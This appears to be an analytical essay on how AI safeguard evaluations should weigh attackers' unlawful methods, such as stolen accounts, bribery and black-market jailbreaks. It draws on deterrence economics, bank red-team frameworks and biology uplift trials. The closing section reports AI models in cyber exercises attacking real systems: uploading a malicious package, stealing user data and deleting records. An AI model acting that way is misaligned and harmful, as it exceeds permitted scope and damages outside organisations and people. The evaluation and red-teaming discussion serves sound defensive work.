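Narayanan and Felten were right that a reassuring number is only as reliable as its assumptions, and that methods improve. Castro (2014), in *Meet the New “De-Identification Deniers”*, compared them to Lord Kelvin, who declared in 1895 that heavier-than-air flying machines were impossible, and warned against underestimating human ingenuity. That warning also applies to the ingenuity of attackers, who now have AI agents to help them.

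Much of the disagreement comes from not separating what a given adversary could achieve from how likely anyone is to try. Yakowitz's "mythical creature" is about likelihood, while Narayanan's 12.5% is about ability. If account theft would work but seems unlikely, an evaluator should report both findings and the evidence for each.

### Serious crimes and minor ones

Excluding unlawful methods makes the least sense when the goal is a serious crime. For example, 1,000 curious people and ten would-be poisoners might want a model's help with toxic chemicals. The curious people all obey the law, but eight of the poisoners would use a stolen account. An evaluation that assumed lawful methods would cover all the curious people but only two of the poisoners.

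The two who would not steal an account may only be afraid of getting caught, and could change their minds if stolen accounts became safer to use. AI Frontiers' *AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries* argues that a developer may underestimate the risk by not considering what malicious people stand to gain, or overestimate it by overlooking the obstacles that society puts in their way. An evaluator can count fear of arrest as one of those obstacles without assuming that people willing to commit murder would refuse to commit a lesser crime, such as stealing a password.

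The case for excluding methods that are prohibited only by a provider's terms of use is even weaker. Someone who breaks those terms usually risks losing an account, which is a trivial loss to a person planning a murder or a large fraud.

### One act, several legal systems

An evaluator who excludes unlawful methods also has to decide which jurisdiction's law to apply. Yakowitz wrote in 2011 that American privacy law restricted the organisations that released data but did not forbid users from re-identifying people in it. In the UK, re-identification can be an offence. If a dataset is published online, an evaluator who excluded crimes might have to count a re-identification carried out in the United States but ignore the same one carried out in the UK.

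Proposed and enacted offences also differ on where the crime begins. Yakowitz proposed an American offence that would apply only when someone disclosed a person's identity and a private fact about them to somebody else, so that researchers could still test datasets. Under the UK offence, matching data to a person can be enough. Phillips, Dove and Knoppers (2017), in *Criminal Prohibition of Wrongful Re-identification*, describe growing calls for such offences. The Strategist's *Anonymous no more?* expects a ban to deter people but notes that they would still be able to re-identify data, just as people can still commit murder despite laws against it.

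No simple rule settles whose law should apply. If a Californian developer applies Californian law, it will ignore methods that are legal for some of its users abroad. If it applies the law of the adversary's country, it has to know where the adversary is, but he may hide his location with a VPN or choose a country with permissive laws. Excluding only methods that are illegal everywhere avoids these problems but would exclude little, because a government can authorise its own spies to break into foreign computers.

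El Emam and Arbuckle argue more narrowly that, for the Heritage Health Prize, anyone who knew a lot about a patient would probably be an acquaintance living in the United States or Canada, where the contest's terms of use were enforceable. This is reasonable for acquaintances, but it doesn't cover a foreign data broker, and a provider with customers around the world can rarely make a similar claim about all its users.

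### Data and weights that nobody can recall

If a provider wrongly ignores stolen accounts on a hosted assistant, it can correct the mistake by improving its login security. It can't correct a similar mistake after publishing a model's weights. Kapoor and colleagues note that a developer can stop distributing them but can't revoke existing copies, and that users can pass copies to each other whatever the developer says.

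Published data has the same problem. Narayanan and Felten contrast it with software, whose makers can send out a fix when somebody finds a flaw. Their example is the records of about 173 million New York taxi trips, whose publisher had poorly disguised the identities of the drivers and cabs. Once somebody had worked out those identities, nobody could undo the leak. Narayanan, Huey and Felten later argued in *A Precautionary Approach to Big Data Privacy* (2015) that released data becomes steadily more vulnerable as techniques improve and more datasets become public.

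Anyone who excludes an unlawful method from the evaluation of a permanent release is therefore predicting that it will stay unimportant for as long as the release is useful to an attacker. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that criminals adopt a method they currently ignore. The chance that they do so within ten years is

$$1-0.95^{10}\approx 40\%.$$

Yakowitz anticipated the objection that society might discover the danger too late, and replied that matching would remain difficult. An adversary who reads a named woman's blog about her cholesterol drug can't be sure she is the fifty-year-old woman from central Vermont in a prescription dataset, because other women there may fit the description. This was a good argument about adversaries searching public sources in 2011, but it is less reassuring when the adversary has a stolen pharmacy database, which could list all the women who fit.

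### When exclusion is reasonable

An evaluator can still reasonably leave unlawful methods out in some situations, most clearly when access is limited to known people with a lot to lose, as when a research institute receives patient data under contract. El Emam and Arbuckle accept less alteration of the data in such cases than for a public release. Stalla-Bourdillon and Knight, in *Anonymous data v. Personal data*, also take contracts and security duties into account, but think the organisation that supplied the data should keep monitoring the situation, because anonymous data can become personal again. The evaluator still needs to assess separately the risk that outsiders will steal the data.

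Leaving out unlawful methods is also reasonable when the evaluation is about lawful behaviour. A developer testing whether its assistant gives ordinary customers bad medical advice doesn't need to include account thieves. A developer may also divide the work, so that one team tests the model's refusals and another tests whether outsiders can steal its weights. This works if the second team actually does the test and someone considers the two results together, along with any method that could defeat both protections.

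Sometimes testing unlawful methods wouldn't change the verdict. If a fraudster can already get everything he needs through his own account, the safeguards have failed, whether or not he could also use stolen accounts. Evaluators with little time can therefore test lawful methods first and stop if those succeed, but if those fail, they still need to test unlawful ones.

In each of these situations, the evaluator should state with the result that unlawful methods were excluded. "Law-abiding customers could not get this information" is a useful finding, but a reader who sees only "the safeguards passed" will probably assume the result covers criminals too.

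## How can illegality be weighed instead of ignored?

To weigh an unlawful method, an evaluator can estimate whether using it would be worthwhile for a particular adversary. Let $V$ be the value of success to the adversary, $p$ the method's chance of success and $c$ its cost in money and time. Let $q$ be the chance of punishment for using the method, and $S$ the marginal sanction, or the extra punishment that the method would bring. With everything expressed in money, the method is worth

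$$pV-c-qS.$$

The adversary chooses the method with the highest result, or does nothing if every result is negative. Evaluators who exclude unlawful methods in effect treat $S$ as infinite, while those who include them without a discount treat it as zero.

This way of thinking about crime comes from economics. In *Crime and Punishment*, Becker (1974, originally 1968) assumes that people commit an offence if they expect to gain more from it than from spending their time and resources on something else. On this view, criminals may have ordinary motives and differ from other people only in what they stand to gain or lose. In *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, Stigler (1974, originally 1970) multiplies the size of a punishment by the chance of receiving it, so a one-in-ten chance of a $1,000 fine counts as an expected loss of $100.

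### A snoop and an extortionist

Suppose a snoop wants to find a neighbour's record in a published set of hospital data. He can search public sources or bribe a hospital clerk. Suppose also that an extortionist wants an AI assistant's help to break into a company's network. She can ask ordinary-looking questions from her own account or take over the account of a trusted customer who gets fuller answers. All the figures are invented.

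| Adversary | Method | $p$ | $c$ | $q$ | $S$ | Worth to the adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snoop, $V$ = £5,000 | Lawful search | 0.4 | £500 | 0 | £0 | £1,500 |
| Snoop, $V$ = £5,000 | Bribery | 0.9 | £1,000 | 0.2 | £50,000 | −£6,500 |
| Extortionist, $V$ = £1,000,000 | Staying within the rules | 0.05 | £500 | 0 | £0 | £49,500 |
| Extortionist, $V$ = £1,000,000 | Taking over an account | 0.4 | £1,000 | 0.2 | £50,000 | £389,000 |

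Bribery would more than double the snoop's chance of success, but its expected punishment of £10,000 is twice what success is worth to him, so he uses only public sources. The extortionist faces the same expected punishment for taking over an account, but it hardly matters to her because the increase in her chance of success is worth £350,000.

The comparison assumes that the expected punishment for extortion is the same on both routes, so it might persuade her to drop the plan but wouldn't affect her choice of method. A successful extortion is probably more likely to be punished than a failed one. But even if only success could lead to punishment, the expected penalty for each success would have to reach about £970,000 before the two routes became equally attractive, and at that point neither would be worth more than about £1,000 to her.

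An adversary switches from a lawful method ($l$) to an unlawful one ($u$) with a better chance of success when

$$V>\frac{c_u-c_l+qS}{p_u-p_l}.$$

With the snoop's options, that happens when the record is worth more than £21,000, and with the extortionist's, when it is worth more than £30,000. The ICO's guidance does not specify how valuable data must be before assessors should expect criminals. This calculation could supply a figure, though it would be only as accurate as the estimates of $q$ and $S$.

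Safeguards can change the threshold. If the hospital blurs its published data so that a lawful search works only 10% of the time, the threshold falls from £21,000 to about £13,000. Someone who values the record at £15,000 now prefers bribery, which raises his chance of success from 40% to 90%. The blurring still protects patients from casual snoops, but an evaluator who tested only public sources would see a large improvement and miss the people who had switched to bribing the clerk.

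The snoop's choice also depends heavily on how likely he thinks punishment is. Bribery becomes his best option if he thinks the chance is below 4%, and a rough American estimate for reported cybercrimes was 0.3%.

The formula gives the same value to a 20% chance of losing £50,000 and a 1% chance of losing £1 million, but a person who dislikes risk would fear the second more. Becker uses a fuller version that allows for attitudes to risk, and shows that if the likelihood of conviction deters offenders more than the severity of punishment does, they must on balance prefer risk. For those offenders, $qS$ overstates the effect of a harsh but unlikely penalty.

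Becker also allows for a person's willingness to commit an illegal act at all. Some people would never bribe a clerk, whatever the record was worth. An evaluator can count that reluctance as another deterrent, but needs some evidence that the adversary has it. An extortionist, for example, probably doesn't have strong scruples about using somebody else's password.

### What one more offence adds

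An evaluator could easily overestimate $S$ by using the full penalty for bribery or account theft. Stigler illustrates the error with a thief who will lose a hand for taking five dollars, and so might as well take $5,000. If the penalty for a minor assault is death, the law offers no further deterrent to murder.

Modern sentencing can have a milder form of this effect. The Sentencing Council's *Totality guideline with proposed changes*, a draft for judges in England and Wales, describes concurrent sentences as ordinarily appropriate for offences that arise from the same incident or facts, such as a robbery and a weapon offence incidental to it. An offender serves concurrent sentences at the same time. The overall sentence must still be proportionate to everything the offender did, so an extra offence can lengthen it.

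The Sentencing Council's consultation response, *Revisions to the Totality guideline*, describes Professor Dhami's research on Crown Court sentences. For most types of offence, the penalties in cases with several offences were the same as or lighter than those in cases with one. This is a good reason not to add up the penalties for each offence and treat the total as a deterrent. It doesn't prove that a further offence adds nothing to the sentence, since the cases may have differed in other ways.

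An unlawful method can also change the chance of punishment for the main crime. Let $F$ be the punishment for the main crime, $q_0$ the chance of receiving it on the lawful route and $q_1$ the chance on the unlawful route. If a court punishes both offences together, the unlawful method changes the expected punishment by

$$q_1S+(q_1-q_0)F.$$

Bribing a clerk creates a witness, so it may increase the chance of punishment for everything else. Stealing an account may reduce that chance, as the hacktivist's stolen keys may have done. Suppose an extortionist faces a punishment equivalent to £500,000, stealing a stranger's account would add £20,000, and using that account cuts her chance of punishment from 10% to 6%. The theft adds £1,200 to her expected punishment, but the lower chance of being punished for extortion removes £20,000. Stealing the account would then be worthwhile even if it gave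 her no better answers than her own account.

Stigler points out an opposing effect, that the state pursues people more tenaciously for large or repeated crimes. An evaluator therefore has to consider how the method affects the whole investigation as well as the punishment for the method itself.

### Versions from security and data protection

Security researchers have used a similar formula to extend Schneier's attack trees. In *Rational Choice of Security Measures via Multi-Parameter Attack Trees*, Buldas, Laud and colleagues give each attack a cost, a chance of success, and separate expected penalties for success and failure. They compare different crimes on one scale. In their main example, a competitor can steal a company's source code by bribing a programmer, hiring a hacker or hiring a robber.

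In another example from Buldas and colleagues, penalties turn an expected gain into an expected loss. An attack costs $14,000 and has a 10% chance of earning $150,000, so without penalties the attacker would expect to gain $1,000. The expected penalties are $2,000 after a success and $1,000 after a failure, which leave the attacker with an expected loss of $100. They call an attack unlikely when its expected outcome is negative. But if the chance of success were 11%, the attacker would expect to gain about $1,400 after penalties. An expected loss of $100 is well within the error of any such estimate, so an evaluator should report how far an attack is from being profitable.

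Buldas and colleagues accept that their approach fits terrorism poorly. A terrorist's gain is hard to price, and the threat of prison does little to deter someone who expects to die. For such an adversary, an evaluator can set $S$ to zero and rely on limits to money, time and skill.

A calculation of the attacker's incentives can also leave out punishment. Wan, Vorobeychik and colleagues (2015), in *A Game Theoretic Framework for Analyzing Re-Identification Risk*, model a publisher of health data and a recipient who tries to identify a person only if the expected gain exceeds the cost. They set that cost at $4 a record, roughly what an online data broker charged. The publisher anticipates the recipient's decision when choosing how precisely to give details such as age. In their case study, the publisher could remove the incentive to attack any record and still share almost as much data as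 under the policy that was best for it overall.

The publisher can use this approach without knowing how well the police enforce the law. Its weak point is the estimate of the recipient's gain, which Wan and colleagues based on fines for violating American health-privacy rules. Those fines are a poor guide to what a record is worth to a stalker. They also modeled an attacker who works from the released data, so the result doesn't cover someone who steals the original records.

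### From one adversary to a population

A widely available system faces many adversaries, and only some of them will find unlawful methods worthwhile. Suppose 1,000 people try to misuse an assistant. Of these, 900 keep to the rules and succeed 0.1% of the time, while 100 break them and succeed 5% of the time. The expected number of successes is

$$900\times0.001+100\times0.05=5.9.$$

An evaluator whose testers kept to the rules would apply the 0.1% rate to everyone and predict one success.

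If $a$ is the success rate for rule-keepers, $b$ the rate for rule-breakers and $s$ the share of rule-breakers, the true rate is

$$(1-s)a+sb=a\left[1+s\left(\frac{b}{a}-1\right)\right].$$

Here $b/a$ is 50, so the true rate is twice the tested rate when $49s=1$, which means about 2% of the population breaks the rules. An evaluator could be right that 98% of would-be misusers follow the rules and still underestimate the number of successes by half.

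The size of the error depends on how much rule-breaking helps. If it made people only twice as likely to succeed, the true rate would be at most double the tested rate, even if everybody broke the rules. Evaluators therefore learn a lot by measuring $b$, even when they have little idea of $s$.

Evaluators also have to avoid treating the population as one average person. Suppose 99 snoops would each pay £5,000 for a record and one blackmailer would pay £1 million, and each can either use public sources or bribe the hospital clerk. The average value of a record to them is £14,950, below the £21,000 at which bribery becomes worthwhile. An evaluator who used the average would conclude that nobody would bribe the clerk, but the blackmailer would.

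### Adversaries who fear detection

Cryptographers have worked on a similar problem in secure multiparty computation, which lets people calculate something together, such as the winner of an auction, without revealing their private information to each other. Designers usually assumed that an adversary was either *semi-honest*, following the procedure but trying to learn extra information from the messages, or *malicious*, free to do anything. Protection against semi-honest adversaries is efficient but weak, whereas protection against malicious ones was often too slow to use.

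In 2007, Aumann and Lindell proposed a middle course in *Security Against Covert Adversaries*. A *covert adversary* is willing to cheat but doesn't want to be caught. They had in mind companies, politicians and diplomats, who might cheat for an advantage but would suffer from the bad publicity. A procedure has a *deterrence factor* of $\varepsilon$ if the honest participants detect any attempt to cheat with probability at least $\varepsilon$.

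In their two-person procedure, one participant prepares an encrypted version of the calculation for the other to run. To discourage rigging, the first participant has to send two versions, and the second opens one at random to check it. Somebody who rigs one version has a 50% chance of being caught, so $\varepsilon=1/2$. With ten versions, $\varepsilon$ rises to 9/10. The simplest form takes only about twice as much work as a procedure that is secure against semi-honest participants alone.

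A cheat who is detected may still get the information. If the information is worth $G$, exposure costs the cheat $L$, and the probability of detection is $\varepsilon$, cheating is unprofitable when $\varepsilon L>G$. For a secret worth £100,000, exposure has to cost the cheat more than £200,000 with two versions, but only about £111,000 with ten.

Aumann and Lindell's guarantee covers every adversary but ensures only a minimum chance of detecting cheating. They considered defining covert adversaries as people whose cheating nobody could detect, but rejected this because it would leave out someone willing to take a one-in-a-million risk of being caught, who might then learn everyone's secrets. An AI provider could similarly measure how often it detects stolen accounts, without first deciding which thieves the risk of detection would deter.

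But detection may not lead to punishment. *Public Verifiability in the Covert Model (Almost) for Free* (2015) points out that in the original approach, the honest participant can't prove the cheating to anyone else. Asharov and Orlandi had addressed this in 2012 by adding a proof that outsiders can check. An AI provider has a harder problem, because detecting a stolen account reveals the victim's name and perhaps nothing about the thief. An anonymous thief may lose only the account, without the damage to reputation that a company may suffer when it's caught cheating its business partners.

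### From red-team effort to estimated risk

The example safety case by Clymer and colleagues shows how a developer can include such losses in a risk estimate. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents the example as a way to connect safeguard tests to decisions about model release.

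The imaginary developer begins with a set of harmful requests written by experts. Red-team members try to get the model to answer them, and the developer grades each answer from 0 for useless to 1 for as helpful as an unprotected model's. The developer then draws a curve for each member that relates the requests they fulfilled to the time they spent getting past the safeguards.

The developer tests bans separately. Banning red-team members during the main test would leave them less time to look for weaknesses, so the developer tells them when it would have banned them and adds time to their score. The developer bases the added time on a second team's attempts to get past the identity checks and on the experts' adjustment for illegal strategies.

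Suppose ten novices a year attempt some harm. Each needs 200 answers, which would take 20 days at ten a day from an unprotected assistant. Refusals add 30 days, and ten bans at five days each add another 50, for a total of 100. If eight of the novices would persist for 20 days but only one would persist for 100, the safeguards reduce the number who finish from eight a year to one.

Now suppose that a stolen account takes half a day to obtain and all ten novices are willing to use one. The bans then add five days instead of 50, the total falls to 55 days, and perhaps three novices finish. These numbers are invented too, but they show that the experts' adjustment can triple the estimated number who finish, even when the red team's results stay the same.

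The model does not account for fear of arrest separately, because Clymer and colleagues assume that the assistant affects risk only through the time an attempt takes. An evaluator can allow for that fear by lowering the estimate of how many people would use stolen accounts, or by counting it as extra days of delay. They acknowledge that some of their assumptions are false, though they think a developer can choose conservative versions. They also warn that too much caution can produce false alarms and burden companies unnecessarily.

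The developer keeps testing after release and simulates what would happen if somebody published a jailbreak that defeated every safeguard. In one simulation, risk takes three months to pass the acceptable limit, which is enough time for a developer that can respond within one month. A developer could run the same simulation for a sudden fall in the price of stolen accounts.

### A ban as a price

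For an adversary with no reputation to lose, a ban is mostly a charge for continuing. The charge consists of the price of a new account, $A$, and the delay in getting it, $d$ days. If the adversary values a day at $w$ and needs $n$ accounts, the total is

$$n(A+wd).$$

The fraudster from the first example needed twenty stolen accounts at $10 each to get help worth $1,000. Suppose each account also takes him half a day to get, and he values his time at $60 a day. Each account then costs him $40 and the total is $800, so the fraud is still profitable. The provider could make it unprofitable with login security that raised the price of a stolen account to $25, which would bring the total to $1,100. Or it could ban him sooner, so that he needed 26 accounts, for a total of $1,040.

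Adversaries can avoid the delay more easily than the purchase price. A fraudster who buys all his accounts in advance can switch to a new one as soon as the provider closes the one he is using, as Alibaba's operators apparently did with their second pool of accounts. Evaluators who measure how long it takes to replace one account should check whether an adversary could prepare the replacements together before multiplying that time by twenty.

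Prices are available for some of these checks. *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025), from the University of Cambridge, describes an index of what sellers charge to pass the text-message check on a new account at more than 500 online platforms, most of them outside AI. Over the year to July 2025, the average price was $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in the UK and $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards cost more and photo identification rules apply. Twenty checks would therefore cost $5.20 with American numbers and $98.60 with Japanese ones. If a provider accepted phone numbers from any country, an adversary could use the cheapest ones.

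The advertised price can also understate the real cost, because some purchases fail. The Cambridge researchers tried to verify false American Facebook accounts and succeeded 21% of the time with one large seller and more than 90% of the time with another. If a buyer paid $0.26 for every attempt, each verified account would cost about $1.24 from the worse seller and less than $0.29 from the better one. A verified account may still be banned too early to be useful. An evaluator should calculate the cost per useful answer, including failed purchases and early bans.

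The developer that Clymer and colleagues describe uses black-market prices in a similar way. It buys jailbreaks when their price falls to what a novice might pay, so that it can fix the weaknesses they exploit. A falling price for stolen accounts would be an equally useful warning, and a provider could track it without buying any accounts.

### Unknown shares and double counting

The number of people who will attempt an attack is usually the hardest figure to estimate. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) modelled nine kinds of cyberattack using the number of attackers, the attempts each makes a year, the chance of success and the damage. Nine security experts estimated how AI would change these figures for one of the attacks, discussed their disagreements and estimated again. They disagreed much more about the numbers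 of attackers and attempts, and about the damage, than about the chances of success.

Part of that difference is unavoidable, because a probability can't exceed 1 but the number of attackers has no fixed upper limit. The difference is still a problem for anyone who weighs illegality by estimating how many people will break the law. Murray and colleagues also used language models to simulate experts, but this doesn't solve the problem, because the models often gave lower estimates for the uncertain quantities and expressed more confidence than the humans did. Murray and colleagues recommend against using their exact numbers for decisions yet.

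An evaluator who doesn't know the share of rule-breakers can calculate the result for several shares. In the population of 1,000, the expected number of successes rises from about 1.5 if 1% break the rules to 10.8 if 20% do. If both results are acceptable, the evaluator doesn't need a better estimate of the share. If only the lower one is, the decision to release the system depends on the unknown share, and the evaluator should tell the people making the decision.

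Evaluators can also count the same deterrent twice if they lower an estimate for illegality when it is already based on past attacks, because records of those attacks describe people whom the law failed to deter. Murray and colleagues, for example, base their estimate of the risk without AI partly on past cases. Suppose 500 people would commit a certain fraud if it were legal, and fear of punishment stops 400 of them, so the records show 100 fraudsters. An evaluator who cuts the 100 to 20 because the law deters 80% of people has removed the deterred people twice and underestimated the number of fraudsters by a factor of five.

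The same mistake is possible with bans. If a method breaks only the provider's terms, the only penalty is usually losing the account. The evaluator can include replacement accounts in the cost $c$ or treat the ban as the sanction $S$, but doing both counts the same loss twice.

Stigler expects criminals, like other workers, to demand more money for riskier work, so the price of a stolen account probably includes some compensation for the thief's risk of prison. An evaluator who uses that price for $c$ should add only the buyer's own risk of punishment, which may be much smaller.

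## How can a lawful tester stand in for an adversary who breaks the law?

Anyone who weighs an unlawful method has to estimate how well it works. The most direct way is to try it, but testers usually can't. They may not bribe a provider's staff, buy stolen passwords, make a weapon or break into a stranger's computer, even if the adversary they are playing would do all of these.

A test can end up simulating a law-abiding adversary even if nobody intended it to. Suppose a red team thinks of six ways to imitate a fraud ring, and its lawyers rule out two. If the other four fail, readers may conclude that a fraud ring couldn't get in, even though two methods went untested.

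The law restricts preparation as well as the attack. The Bank of England's guide to CBEST, its programme for testing banks against cyberattacks, says that knowledge of a bank's internal network is often the hardest thing to get by legal and ethical means. A lawful team may fail because it knows less than a criminal would, and more skill or a few extra days may not make up for that.

### Giving testers what a crime would have bought

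Bank regulators have used granted steps to deal with this problem for more than a decade. In CBEST, which began in 2014, and TIBER-EU, a similar framework from the European Central Bank (ECB), professional testers attack a bank's live systems, imitating the attackers most likely to threaten that bank. Only a small control team inside the bank knows about the test, so the security staff respond as they would to real intruders. Some institutions must now undergo such tests under an EU regulation on digital resilience that has applied since January 2025 (ECB, 2025).

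The ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) acknowledges that real attackers may have months to prepare and don't share the testers' "moral, ethical and legal boundaries". Testers may not do anything illegal, and their contracts should prohibit blackmail and threatening or bribing employees. Instead, the bank being tested can give testers a "leg-up", such as access to its internal network or information about a target. Any information the bank provides in advance should be something an advanced attacker could have obtained with more time and fewer scruples.

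The bank and the testers agree on a plan beforehand. According to the ECB's *TIBER-EU Red Team Test Plan Guidance* (2025), it lists the techniques testers may and may not use and, for each possible leg-up, what they would receive, who would provide it and by when. The testers first try to get in without help. If they are stuck and have no reasonable alternative, the control team and the supervising authority's test manager can approve the leg-up, which the testers then record. Without help, a team could spend the whole attack phase, which lasts at least 12 weeks, on the first barrier and learn nothing about the others.

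The *TIBER-NO Leg-Up Guidance* (2023) from Norges Bank, Norway's central bank, explicitly lists ethical limits among the reasons for helping testers. For example, the tested bank's control team can stand in for an insider whom the testers could not recruit. The team may not switch off the defences the testers are supposed to face, because the result would no longer reflect the bank's real security.

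CBEST treats corrupt insiders in a similar way. The Bank of England tells a bank and its testers to agree on the imagined insider's account and level of access, and to consider using real staff profiles and devices. Its *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025), which summarises 13 assessments, reports that testers most often imitated state actors, organised criminals and malicious insiders. They exploited networks with too few internal barriers and passwords that staff had saved in spreadsheets. Both weaknesses matter most when an attacker is already inside, and a team that never got past the perimeter might have missed them.

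A granted step measures only part of an attack. Let $g$ be the chance that the adversary obtains the step unlawfully, and $h$ the chance of success after that. The whole attack succeeds with probability

$$gh.$$

Suppose one bribery attempt in ten produces a working staff account ($g$ = 0.1), and testers who are given such an account reach the payment system half the time ($h$ = 0.5). The chance of success is then 5%. Readers might take it to be zero if the report left out bribery, or 50% if the report omitted the fact that the bank had supplied the account. The test provides evidence about $h$, but evidence about $g$ has to come from other sources, such as past cases or black-market prices.

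Sometimes $g$ doesn't matter. If testers who are given a staff account still fail, the bank has little need to estimate how many of its employees would take a bribe. This holds only if the account is as useful as a bribed employee, who could also explain how the bank works and warn the attacker about its monitoring. But an employee might also report the bribe offer, and a test that starts with the account leaves out that risk. A granted step can therefore make an attack look either harder or easier than it is.

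AI developers already grant evaluators a step when they give them a model without refusals, which stands in for one whose safeguards an adversary has beaten. The AI Security Institute explains in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* that without such a model, evaluators may have to get round the safeguards themselves to see what the model can do. A separate safeguard evaluation still has to measure how hard the safeguards are to beat.

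Providers can also grant accounts. A red team imitating a fraudster with twenty stolen accounts could get twenty from the provider. These should resemble established customers' accounts, because a provider that watches new or suspicious accounts more closely could otherwise catch the testers sooner than it would catch the fraudster. The team then measures what it can do with the accounts, and the evaluator separately estimates their price.

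### Harmless substitutes for dangerous work

Some steps are too dangerous to allow, even in a test. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model helps novices make a biological weapon can't let them make one. The AI Security Institute instead uses a proxy, a harmless task that requires similar abilities, and checks with experts in the field that it is a good substitute.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind, held in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Each participant could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The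 trial combined a proxy with a granted step, because the models, from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous biology.

The five tasks represented the stages of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants practised measuring liquids, grew cells, assembled DNA, produced a harmless virus that laboratories use to carry genes into cells, and measured genetic material. Nobody taught them how to do the tasks or told them which materials to choose. The main outcome was whether a participant completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

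| Outcome | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three central tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The trial found no significant benefit from AI on the main outcome, but with only nine successes it could easily have missed a real benefit. The 95% confidence interval for the AI group's success rate runs from about a quarter of the control group's rate to 2.6 times that rate. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial assuming that 18.8% would succeed without AI and 40.4% with it. The difference on the cell-growing task fell just short of statistical significance.

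Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance, and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants with AI also tended to get further through the tasks, even when they didn't finish. These results suggest that the mid-2025 models gave a modest benefit. Those models are now several generations old, and Hong and colleagues caution against using the result as a worst-case estimate.

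The proxy also left out some of the steps where a criminal would be most likely to break the law. Both groups had a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials. A real adversary would have to buy these, steal them or deceive a supplier, then join the separate tasks into one project. The organisers also blocked email and messaging, so participants couldn't ask anyone for help, whereas a criminal might pay a trained technician.

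These omissions affect the estimate of uplift as well as the overall chance of success. If $g_1$ and $h_1$ are the chances of obtaining a laboratory and then succeeding in it with AI, and $g_0$ and $h_0$ are the same chances without AI, the uplift is

$$g_1h_1-g_0h_0.$$

The trial provides evidence about $h_1$ and $h_0$ only. Suppose AI made no difference inside the laboratory, where 6% succeeded either way, but raised the chance of obtaining a laboratory from 1% to 3%. A trial that supplied the laboratory would find no effect, even though the overall chance of success would triple from 0.06% to 0.18%. Evaluators could test the step of obtaining a laboratory with another proxy, such as asking experts to grade plans for equipping one for harmless work.

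The choice of proxy can change the answer considerably. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested novices on biology problems they could solve at a computer. Novices with access to several AI models did better than those without on seven of eight sets of problems, and beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. The models often did even better alone. The laboratory trial shows that answering questions about an experiment is much easier than carrying it out, so this study alone doesn't establish that AI has removed most of a novice's disadvantage. An adversary needs to be able to answer such questions and carry out the experiment, so evaluators should use both kinds of test.

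In the laboratory trial, four of the 76 people in the internet group admitted that they had broken the rules by occasionally using AI tools for the study. Excluding them changed none of the conclusions, but these were paid volunteers who had agreed to the rules and had little to gain by breaking them.

### Permission to break the rules

Testers can also ask for permission. This works best for methods that only a provider's terms of use prohibit, since the provider can waive its own terms. Permission can also make some normally criminal acts lawful. Entering a bank's building without authority may be a crime, but TIBER-EU testers can enter with the bank's formal consent if they stay within the law.

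Independent researchers have more trouble getting permission than testers a developer has hired. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, argued that terms of use and the threat of losing an account discourage independent testing of AI models. They proposed that developers promise not to sue people who do research in good faith and follow the developer's rules for disclosing weaknesses (a legal safe harbour), and not to close their accounts for that research (a technical safe harbour). To stop misusers from posing as researchers, an independent body could approve applicants in advance, or researchers could appeal against a ban.

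Developers have adopted parts of this proposal. Longpre and colleagues report that OpenAI responded to an early draft by extending its legal protection to research on model vulnerabilities and academic research on model safety, though exactly which activities this covered remained unclear. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice also promise not to retaliate against independent evaluators who meet its conditions. A promise not to sue is less useful if the provider's automated systems can still ban the researcher mid-test. The ban may be useful evidence about the safeguards, but the researcher, like a criminal who had been banned, then needs another account to continue.

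American copyright law creates a separate risk for testers. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids people to bypass technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software. The Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions every three years. In October 2024 the Librarian renewed an exemption for good-faith security research until October 2027, but rejected a proposed one for research into bias and other undesirable behaviour in AI models. The Copyright Office had advised that the researchers' difficulties came mainly from other sources, such as providers' control over accounts, which an exemption would not change. Researchers who study security flaws therefore have clearer protection than those who study a model's harmful answers, although jailbreaking with ordinary prompts may not involve bypassing an access control.

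A provider can let testers attack its own service, but it cannot authorise attacks on its customers' computers or another company's network. TIBER-EU therefore recommends that banks' contracts with technology suppliers allow testing on the suppliers' systems. Similarly, the UK's exemption for people who test anonymised data covers only re-identification.

### When tests reached real systems

In 2026, several AI models went beyond what anybody had permitted. Anthropic describes four such incidents in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September. Each took place during an exercise in which a Claude model had to break into a fictional target and find hidden information. An outside company, which Anthropic named as Irregular in its July disclosure, built all four exercises. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration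 mistake had left them connected.

In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a website where programmers share Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records. An internal research model broke into other organisations' accounts but stopped when it concluded that they were real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 also broke into outside systems after it failed to abort its task.

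Anthropic had deliberately switched off the models' cybersecurity safeguards, which is sensible when evaluators want to measure what a model can do. But this made the remaining barriers more important, and two were missing. The network was open, and none of the prompts specified which systems the model could attack. Human testers at a bank would have had a written plan listing forbidden techniques, a list of systems in scope, and regular meetings with the control team. These models ran for 10 to 34 hours without equivalent limits.

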